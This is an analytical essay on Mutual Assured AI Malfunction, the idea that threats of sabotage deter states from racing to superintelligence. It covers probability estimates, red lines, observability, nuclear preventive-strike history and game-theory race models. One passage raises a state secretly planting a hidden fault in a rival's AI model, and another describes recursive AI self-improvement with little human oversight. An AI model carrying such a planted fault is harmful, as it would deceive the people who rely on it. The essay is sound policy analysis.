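Sabotage, missile strikes and a blockade of Taiwan would all hurt China badly. A threat would hurt it far less if Washington gave way before Beijing had to act. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that threats of sabotage will hold back any state that tries to dominate the others through AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could always destroy it in return. The debate since then has mostly been about incentives, and its few numbers are one analyst's guesses.

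### The argument for MAIM

A government that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear both the rival's new power and the chance that the rival would lose control of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises would not ease the fear of the rival's power. Russia, for example, would not feel safer because the US said its intentions were peaceful.

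Both fears are greatest during what they call an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. A small lead could grow fastest then, and people would have little oversight of what the systems were building.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think that states have the means to attack frontier projects, because data centres are exposed, security is lax and the chip supply is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that developers need to stay competitive. If the US government understood its position, it would therefore expect a rush to build superintelligence to end in a wrecked project, and perhaps a war, and would decide not to try. China would face the same prospect if it took the lead.

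### Prediction and recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented MAIM both as the situation great powers are in by default and as something governments should strengthen. Wildeford and Delaney said the paper blurred the two claims, and a defender of the theory conceded that it could have been clearer. According to the defender, the first claim is a prediction that states can spy on and cripple any project that needs a vast amount of compute in one place, and will want to if a rival's lead grows large. The second is a recommendation that states keep their projects open to attack even when technology makes them easier to hide.

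Even if the prediction is right, the recommendation could be bad. Delaney compares three outcomes: the threats lead to nuclear war, they lead to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States builds superintelligence alone. Someone who thinks superintelligence can't be made safe without a long pause might accept some risk of missile strikes to get one, but someone who cares most about avoiding nuclear war would not. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium in a world of mutual sabotage threats. They rate both risks as high if the US government races ahead with a national project. They work at MIRI, a nonprofit, and favour a worldwide halt over either scenario.

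The recommended measures include talks about red lines, inspections, and a ladder of hostile acts that starts with mild ones. Hendrycks and Khoja say that without these measures, states would still sabotage each other, but with less warning.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the original paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Each government would probably choose the interpretation that suited it. If both believed they were defending themselves, they would find it hard to back down.

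### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises and gives a rough probability for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

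Multiplying them gives 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.252, or about 25%.

The first premise depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence. If those doubts are wrong, Beijing may notice the danger too late. It is also easier for spies to report what American companies are building than to predict its effects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security analysts already take it seriously, and that we should assume their Chinese counterparts do too.

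In support of the second premise, Delaney points out that the US has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it opposed, and that most states will take great risks to stay sovereign. But China would also have reasons for restraint, including fear of a wider war. The third premise is more plausible because American voters care little about dominating the world and would care a lot about avoiding nuclear war. A president could also present a slowdown as a safety precaution, which would make it look less like surrender. But hawks might still prevail, and Wildeford and Delaney add that any deal made under threat could look like giving in to blackmail.

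The table shows how the total changes with the inputs. Apart from the first row, the numbers are illustrations.

| Case | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Beijing is nearly certain to be alarmed | 90% | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Beijing mostly dismisses superintelligence | 40% | 60% | 60% | 14% |
| Beijing is much more afraid of war | 70% | 30% | 60% | 13% |
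| Washington is much more defiant | 70% | 60% | 30% | 13% |
| Every estimate is 10 points higher | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% |
| Every estimate is 10 points lower | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |

For the total to pass 50%, all three premises would need to be about 80% likely.

Delaney describes the premises as largely independent. The multiplication doesn't require independence, because the second and third figures are already conditional on the earlier ones. But independence does matter if the 60% figures are averages over different kinds of crisis. Suppose Washington would back down in 60% of crises and Beijing can partly tell which, so it attacks in 80% of those crises and 30% of the others. Beijing still attacks 60% of the time overall, but mostly when Washington would back down. The combined probability rises to 34%, and the chance of an attack that Washington defies falls from 17% to 8%.

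The size of the prize could have the opposite effect. Suppose superintelligence looks imminent in half of the crises, and in those China attacks 80% of the time and Washington yields 30% of the time, while in the rest the figures are 40% and 90%. Both averages are still 60%, but the total falls to 21%, and the chance that China attacks and Washington doesn't yield rises to 21%. This second case seems closer to the situation in MAIM, where China is desperate and the United States is about to win something enormous.

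The 25% also leaves out the possibility that the threat alone makes the US slow down. The second premise counts as true only if Chinese attacks cause a delay, but if the threat worked perfectly, there would be no attacks. Delaney does mention that a US government that expected to be attacked and then to retreat might choose not to race, at least visibly. The 25% is closer to the chance that China does serious damage to American AI and Washington then settles. On the same figures, the chance that China causes a six-month delay, whether or not Washington settles, is 42%.

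### Could Beijing see the danger coming?

To threaten dangerous projects, China has to know which ones are dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that it can. First, outsiders can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are harder to see. Partly for this reason, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials and many leading developers in January 2025. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report and leaders to act. Third, the work is spread across many companies and sites, so there is more to watch. Fourth, a spy who watches a project can also steal from it, so watching raises tensions.

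Misjudging US progress in either direction could be disastrous. Beijing might mistake a new American data centre for a bid for superintelligence when the company only wanted to serve more customers. Or it might notice a breakthrough too late to respond. Fear of missing a breakthrough encourages early attacks, and each government knows that the other is under the same pressure.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposed inspections would help. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a recommendation, but it does little to support MAIM as a prediction, because threats based on bad information are likely to come at the wrong time. Still, monitoring the other side is easier for China than for the US, since the AI Frontiers article describes Chinese companies as much harder to infiltrate than American ones.

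According to Barnett and Scher, a state must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project in less than the "breakout time", which is how long its rival needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Suppose Beijing needs two months to learn that an American company has fully automated its research, then works through five increasingly severe acts, giving Washington six weeks to respond to each. This takes about nine months. If the company needs a year to get from automated research to superintelligence, Beijing finishes with three months to spare. If the company needs only six months, Beijing has to skip most of the warnings or start earlier, on weaker evidence.

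Most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that this could be too short for a rival to notice and respond. Governments could lengthen the time by dismantling data centres or deleting their most capable models, which Barnett and Scher compare to the naval treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped warships. The two countries would then be practising arms control, with sabotage only as a last resort against cheating.

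### Where would the red line be?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but companies automate AI research a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. If each American step is small, China never has a clear moment to object. Rendall and colleagues think an intelligence explosion may arguably have begun already, because AI coding agents now do a crucial share of AI engineering.

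Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at recursion, when a huge fleet of AI systems is building the next generation on its own. They think a rival would then clearly have grounds to disrupt the work. They also say a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American grid.

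The vague threat in that example may have stopped China from turning off the power, but it did not keep the Volt Typhoon hackers out of American utilities. In the same way, a vague Chinese threat might stop the United States from starting a recursion but not from preparing everything it needs for one. Such preparation may be even harder to deter than the hacking, because training AI models is ordinary business, while breaking into a power company is plainly hostile.

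MIRI thinks that drawing the line at automated research would be far too late, because a decisive advantage may follow soon after. An earlier line is hard to draw, since a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended that. Developers also cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can keep improving it after the main training run.

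Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI objects that a state may need inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can start with ordinary spying and add formal verification later. That could work for China as long as its spies can get into American companies.

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can observe, such as chip factories and large concentrations of compute. That would work better in a treaty than in a Chinese ultimatum, because the United States already has far more compute than China and keeps adding to it. China would have to either demand that Washington stop adding compute at once or set the line higher and let the US extend its lead first.

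### What if sabotage only delays the project?

Washington would lose its project by obeying the threat, but it would also lose it if it refused and the sabotage worked. Rehman and colleagues therefore doubt that even a credible threat would stop a determined government, because refusing would leave it little worse off than obeying.

A simple calculation shows the size of the problem. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, *B* the value of success, *C* the cost of the project and *D* any further damage Washington suffers if the project fails. Going ahead pays, on average, if

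**B × (1 − p) − D × p > C**

Suppose superintelligence is worth 20 times the cost of the project to build it, and the US risks losing only the project. Washington should then go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 95% chance of success. If failure would also draw Washington into a conflict that costs 10 times as much as the project, that threshold falls to 63%.

No covert method looks close to 95% reliable. MIRI points out that engineers monitor training runs closely and can return to the last good version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. Sabotage that only delays the project deters even less, unless China can catch up in the meantime. MIRI concludes that an effective threat would have to include punishment beyond the AI project, which would make the threat much more dangerous.

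Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway, but they think the threat would still be useful. It would force the state to spend money on protection instead of research. China could also direct its threats at the riskiest methods, above all recursion, which would give American developers a reason to choose safer ones. And if Washington ignored every warning, it would reveal its intentions.

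Delaney suggests an easier way for China to reduce the value of success. China could hide a fault in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The US armed forces might then hesitate to trust the model with weapons or war plans. They could test for the fault, but proving that a model has no hidden faults is hard.

### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. The victim of a nuclear attack knows it is under attack and usually knows by whom, still has missiles to fire back, and has little left to lose. Under MAIM, China would have to act first, in peacetime and on its own reading of uncertain evidence, while it still had almost everything to lose. Wildeford and Delaney regard this, along with the doubts about red lines and visibility, as the main weakness of the analogy.

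Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their theory never depended on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to disable the project before it succeeds. On this view, sabotage can stop a project whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur.

That is true of sabotage meant to stop a project. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want the early, mild attacks to serve as a warning that the other side has crossed a line. Hidden sabotage can't do that, so China would have to let Washington know who was responsible, which would expose China to retaliation. The comparison with Iran is also flawed because Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States has thousands.

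Norms could change. Hendrycks and Khoja note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They make an exception for a visible intelligence explosion, when leaders might take the kind of risk the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis.

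### Would Washington call the bluff?

China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, as Delaney observes, so American officials might not take the next one seriously. China could persuade them by escalating gradually, from small cyberattacks to damaging equipment. Each step would make the next more believable, and both sides would have time to negotiate.

But the early steps would also use up some of China's options, and Barnett and Scher worry that China could eventually run out of usable methods. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider what happens if better security, perhaps with help from AI, makes covert sabotage impossible. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which they call a dangerously unstable situation.

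The United States could also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, strengthens their defences and hides their progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The defender who replied to them agreed that the strategy was plausible, though destabilising. If it halved Delaney's second and third probabilities, the overall probability would fall from 25% to about 6%.

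Mueller and Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, have since proposed alternatives that depend less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI resilient enough to discourage conflict without slowing its development. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) adds mutual restraint and assurance.

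### What a believable Chinese threat would need

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The right-hand column applies them to a Chinese threat against American AI.

| Condition | What China would need |
|---|---|
| The US cannot reach superintelligence without crossing the line | A line well before research is fully automated |
| China can tell when the US crosses it | Spies inside the leading companies, or inspections |
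| Washington knows where the line is | A statement that names the forbidden activity, followed by private talks |
| China is able to carry out the threat | Ways to hit several developers at once, with some in reserve after the first attack |
| China is willing to carry it out | Small attacks that Washington can trace to Beijing, and visible preparation for the response |
| The penalty outweighs the prize | Near-certain failure of the project, or harm that goes well beyond it |
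| The other side weighs costs and benefits | A US government that can make private companies stop |

The last condition matters because American companies make many of the key decisions about AI. A threat to the White House achieves nothing if the president cannot or will not restrain them.

China would also have to offer to limit its own AI development. If it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the US government would see the sabotage as an attempt to take the lead and would probably escalate. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI too. An American president could more easily accept a mutual halt than a demand that only the United States stop, provided each side could check that the other had stopped.

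None of the Chinese warnings described in earlier sections named any AI research that had to end. They concerned chip controls, Taiwan and American strikes on Chinese data centres.

In April 2025, MIRI asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from using export controls. The American lead may still be too small. The defender of MAIM argued generally that if the gap is small and both sides expect it to stay small, neither has much reason to attack. Another possibility is that Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence, or would never risk a war over it. Both explanations are consistent with a lead of four to eight months, so the claim that MAIM already describes the world is hard to test.

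A much larger US lead would test whether threats of sabotage could make Washington slow down, but it would be a bad time for Beijing to make its first threat. Washington would be close to its goal and would have the most reason to assume Beijing was bluffing and continue. An earlier threat would have a better chance of working, but Beijing would have to make it before knowing whether the lead would ever become dangerous.

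## What happened when states tried to stop a rival's weapon?

Several governments have considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites since 1941, along with many that leaders planned but called off. These cases are the closest precedents for a Chinese decision about whether to attack American AI, though AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect both the decision and the result of an attack.

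### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments ran the early bomb projects themselves, in secret. Private companies build frontier AI, so an attack on it would also harm investors and customers around the world.

AI also has far more civilian uses than a nuclear programme, though the purpose of a nuclear plant can be unclear too. Osiraq, the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981, was officially a civilian plant under international inspection. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. China might not trust American assurances about a data centre, just as Israel did not trust Iraq's assurances about Osiraq.

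A nuclear programme has to produce a known amount of uranium or plutonium before it can make a bomb, and other countries can usually detect the first test. An attacker therefore knows roughly what it has to prevent. AI improves a little at a time and has no equivalent of the first test.

The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that software can be copied. A stock of enriched uranium takes years to produce and can only be in one place, while a developer can copy model weights to another site within hours. The nuclear record therefore probably overstates how much time China could gain by destroying buildings and understates what it could gain by theft.

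### Rivals that held back

The Soviet Union in the 1940s is the closest match to China's position, because its rival was ahead in building a possibly decisive weapon. It responded with espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It still had to find its own uranium and build its own reactors, much as China would still need chips to run a stolen model.

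Stalin had good reasons not to attack. His spies were helping him catch up, the war had devastated his country, and he had no practical way to destroy plants in the United States. His army could also threaten western Europe while he waited for a bomb. He left no known explanation, so these reasons are inferred from his situation.

The United States had the opposite problem, an atomic monopoly that it expected to lose. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war against the Soviet Union was widespread after 1945, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans did not like to think of themselves as striking first. There were also military doubts. In May 1949 a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

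The Soviet Union tested its bomb that August, far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. In *NSC-68* (1950), a secret strategy paper, the National Security Council expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years, but still recommended "means short of war". The Council thought that American atomic weapons could open the way to victory in a long war, but that force alone would not improve the American position. Washington decided to strengthen its own forces rather than attack.

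Washington came closer to attacking China. President Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear test would be the worst event of the 1960s, and he wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear plants. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the planning from declassified files. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy tried to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. The Joint Chiefs then planned a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear one. American and Taiwanese officials also discussed a commando raid, though Kennedy doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men would get through.

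Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, set out the case against an attack in April 1964:

- American intelligence might not have found all the important sites.
- An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- Much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack.

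He also thought the danger was smaller than Kennedy had feared. A China with a few bombs would still be far weaker than the United States and would probably stay cautious.

On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers agreed to let China's nuclear test go ahead unless the United States and China were already fighting, and Johnson approved. He was weeks away from an election and wanted to avoid a war with China. The Soviet ambassador rebuffed another US approach later that month, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

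The doubts about American intelligence were justified. The CIA expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Analysts thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, when it had been making highly enriched uranium since January. A raid on Baotou, where the CIA thought China was making plutonium, would have left Lanzhou untouched. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. The United States instead used trade controls to try to keep advanced equipment out of the Chinese programme, as it now does with AI chips.

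In 1969 Moscow considered the attack it had refused to discuss with Kennedy. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that year, and in August Moscow threatened China's nuclear sites. Fuhrmann says the Soviet Union seriously considered a strike, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant to carry one out. Moscow's reasons for holding back are less well documented than Washington's. China already had nuclear weapons and a huge army, and the Nixon administration let Moscow know that it opposed an attack. The threat may have helped bring China back to border talks that autumn, but China kept building nuclear weapons.

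### Rivals that attacked

Many attacks on nuclear plants happened during wars that had other causes. In the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A commando raid failed in 1942, and heavy bombing in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. When Germany tried to move the remaining heavy water in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry that carried it.

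The cases in the table are more relevant to AI because a main aim of the attackers was to stop a nuclear programme. None of the targets had nuclear weapons.

| Attack | How the target could retaliate | Delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli raid on Iraq, 1981 | Weakly, because it was already at war with Iran | Disputed: years, or possibly none | Started a larger secret programme |
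| Israeli raid on Syria, 2007 | Missiles and chemical weapons, which it did not use | No known attempt to rebuild | Bulldozed the site |
| Stuxnet against Iran, found in 2010 | Missiles, allied militias and hackers | From very little to two years | Replaced the machines and expanded the programme |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Missiles | From a few months to two years or more | Kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
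| American and Israeli campaign against Iran, from February 2026 | Missiles, drones and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz | Unknown without inspections | Attacked Gulf states and kept its uranium |

**Iraq.** Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osiraq reactor in a single raid, which killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Researchers still disagree about what the raid achieved. Fuhrmann cites *Attacking the Atom*, his study with Kreps of whether bombing affects proliferation, as evidence that earlier strikes caused delays. Another political scientist, Dan Reiter, argues that Osiraq was a poor route to a bomb and that the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one. Both could be partly right. Iraq lost its reactor and turned to enriching uranium, which it could do in secret. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it didn't know they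 existed.

**Syria** was the clearest success. Israel bombed the reactor at al Kibar before it was running, and Syria had no other important nuclear site. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback". Few leaders criticised Israel after the raid. The Israeli government did not admit to it for more than ten years, which probably made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. But the civil war that began in 2011 would have disrupted any new programme, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the bombing caused.

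**Stuxnet** was a computer worm that attacked the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. It changed their speed until some broke, while showing operators normal readings. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it, but neither has admitted it. American officials told reporters it had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Sceptics point out that Iran removed only about 1,000 centrifuges, soon replaced them and went on to produce more enriched uranium than before. The worm also spread to computers outside Iran, where security researchers found it in 2010. Iran built up its own hacking forces, and the United States later charged Iranian hackers with attacks on American banks.

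**Iran, 2025.** Israel bombed Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and the United States joined with its heaviest conventional bombs. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the main sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Some of the difference may come from different measures of recovery, because Iran could restart a few centrifuges much sooner than it could rebuild the whole programme.

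Iran then made its programme harder to observe. The Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that Iran still let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged sites, but not into the bombed ones. Inspectors could no longer account for 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, from which Iran could make as many as ten bombs. The uranium was enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons usually need.

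**Iran, 2026.** The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again only eight months after their previous campaign, and two days after a round of nuclear talks had ended without a deal. In April, the head of the UN's nuclear agency thought most of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, according to Iran International's *Majority of Iran's highly enriched uranium likely still at Isfahan site* (2026). Both campaigns had hit that site. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that retrieving and disposing of the uranium would take weeks or months and require special machinery and protective suits. In August, five months into the campaign, experts still thought Iran might have enough uranium for ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*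 (2026).

Retaliation also changed what the two sides negotiated. According to JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium*, talks to end the war focused on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, although Washington still demanded that Iran hand over its enriched uranium.

Two bombing campaigns in Iran wrecked buildings and machines, but the most valuable material apparently survived. Model weights would be even harder to destroy, so bombing may not stop a rival's AI development.

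### What the statistics add

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, look for the conditions that make attacks likely. Their data cover all known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They find that three things make this more likely:

- a history of violent conflict between the two states
- a highly autocratic target
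- conflicting interests in foreign policy

The estimate for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The usual 95% range is therefore

**2.845 ± 1.96 × 1.006, or about 0.9 to 4.8**

The effect is clearly positive, but its size is very uncertain. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate. That rules out a calculation error but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps chose and classified the cases well. Later research suggests that "autocratic" is too broad a category, and that states under one unchecked leader account for most of the link between nuclear programmes and conflict.

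The result that matters most for China comes from an earlier version of the paper, in which Fuhrmann and Kreps report that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. They conclude that leaders will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough.

We can learn little from this finding about an attack on the United States, because the study is about targets without nuclear weapons. The data also include attacks that leaders considered but did not carry out. Counting these together with real attacks tends to hide the effect of deterrence. For example, the American plans of 1963 and 1964 would count as evidence of willingness to attack China, although fear of war helped to stop them.

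Individual cases suggest that leaders do weigh the consequences of an attack. Fuhrmann says that Washington held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because it expected severe military consequences. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant several times in the 1980s but feared international condemnation. He also notes that many such practical factors were not statistically significant in the analysis. That may be because a rival that can hit back hard is also more frightening, which gives leaders more reason both to attack and to hold back.

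The American case only partly fits the statistical pattern. China and the United States fought each other in Korea, and their interests conflict today. But the United States is a democracy, and all the non-nuclear states in Fuhrmann's survey that were attacked were non-democracies. He argues that legislatures and courts make democracies more predictable, and so less threatening. American democracy might not reassure Chinese leaders much if they thought the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

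### Who attacks whom

In most of the peacetime cases, the attacker was stronger than its target and already had the weapon it wanted to keep from the other side. China, by contrast, would be trying to stop a stronger country that was ahead in AI.

In a few cases, the weaker side wanted to attack its rival's nuclear program but could not do it effectively. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during the crisis of 1967, but Israel attacked first. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona after the Osiraq raid but could not get help from Iraq or the Soviet Union. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed.

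Attacks on the nuclear programmes of nuclear-armed states are extremely rare. Fuhrmann names four cases in which people at least proposed one:

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| United States against the Soviet Union, 1950s | Some prominent Americans called for strikes, but the government did not attack |
| Soviet Union against China, 1969 | Moscow made threats but did not attack |
| Libya against Israel, 1981 | Libya looked for partners and found none |
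| Iraq against Israel, 1991 | Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the Gulf War and missed |

The only attack came during a war in which the United States was already bombing Iraq. Nuclear weapons seem to give less protection once a war has started. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine used hidden drones to attack Russian bases that housed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

The other three cases are too few to rule out a peacetime attack. Even if each had a 50% chance of ending in an attack, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none did. The long periods in which nuclear rivals left each other's programmes alone are stronger evidence of restraint. But none of those rivals expected the other to gain anything like superintelligence, so the stakes may have been lower than in an AI race.

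Governments also hide the evidence. In 1988, historians first documented Kennedy's interest in attacking China, and Robert Johnson's 1964 study was still mostly secret when Burr and Richelson wrote about it. Other governments may have come close to attacking a nuclear rival without outsiders finding out. The record of sabotage is even less complete, because a victim that blamed an accident or bad engineering would not have reported an attack.

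## What do game theory and war games predict?

None of the countries in the nuclear cases expected a rival to build superintelligence, so researchers have also turned to game theory and war games. In a game-theory model, they list the choices open to each side, put a value on every outcome and calculate what each side would choose if it wanted the best result for itself. In a war game, people play officials in an invented crisis and decide what to do.

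### A race with two choices

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a simple race between two countries, here called the United States and China. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on safety.

One country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*. The other receives a smaller payoff, *B*, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as an AI that nobody controls, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

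The table gives the US payoff in each case, and China's payoffs are the mirror image. The formulas come from the RAND model. The numbers are illustrative, calculated with *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 30%.

| US choice | China's choice | Payoff to the US | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate | Baseline | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 46 |
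| Baseline | Accelerate | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 30 |

At the lower cost, if China keeps to the baseline, the United States gets 66 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. If China accelerates, the United States gets 50 by accelerating and 34 by holding back. The United States does better by accelerating in both cases, and so does China. Both therefore end up with 50, although both would have had 60 if they had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did.

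At the higher cost, the United States prefers to hold back if China does (60 against 46) but still prefers to race if China races (30 against 14). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both countries do better if both hold back, but each prefers to do so only if it expects the other to.

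Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does when

**(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c***

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating when its rival doesn't. Here, accelerating raises its chance of finishing first by 20 percentage points, and first place is worth 80 more than second, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

The result therefore depends as much on what happens to the loser as on the size of the prize. Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, so even the loser gains from AGI. A Chinese government that expected to lose power if it came second would give *B* a large negative value. With a cost of 30, any value of *B* below −50 turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

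The model also assumes that a second reckless country adds no danger. Once China accelerates, the United States bears the cost *c* whatever it does, so holding back would only reduce its chance of winning. Suppose instead that the cost is 30 if one country races and 50 if both do. If China raced, the United States would get 14 by holding back and 10 by racing too, so it would hold back. A race between the two would then not be stable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this change would alter the game.

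### What changes when the game repeats

Governments can revise their plans every year, so their choices resemble a game with repeated rounds. If both sides knew which round was the last, each would accelerate in it, because the other could no longer punish it. Expecting that, each would also accelerate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If neither side knows when the game will end, the threat of later punishment can keep both to a deal.

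AGI complicates this because the game ends when somebody builds it. Abraham and colleagues therefore give each round a probability *p* of passing without AGI. In such a round, both countries collect an interim return, such as the income from ordinary AI products. Call this return *C* for each country when both hold back, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country must choose one pace for the whole race, restraint is stable when

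**((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F***

With a cost of 10, the term in square brackets equals 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, *C* must exceed *F* by about 0.7. If the chance is 50%, *C* must exceed *F* by 6, so restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. Requiring *C* to exceed *F* at all is demanding, because a country that moves faster would normally expect to earn more from its products before AGI arrives.

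With a cost of 30, the bracket is −14 and the effect reverses. Restraint can then survive even if accelerating alone yields up to 1.6 more per round when AGI is distant, and up to 14 more when it is close. Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in each round as one factor that helps cooperation, but it helps only when the gain from racing exceeds the shared cost.

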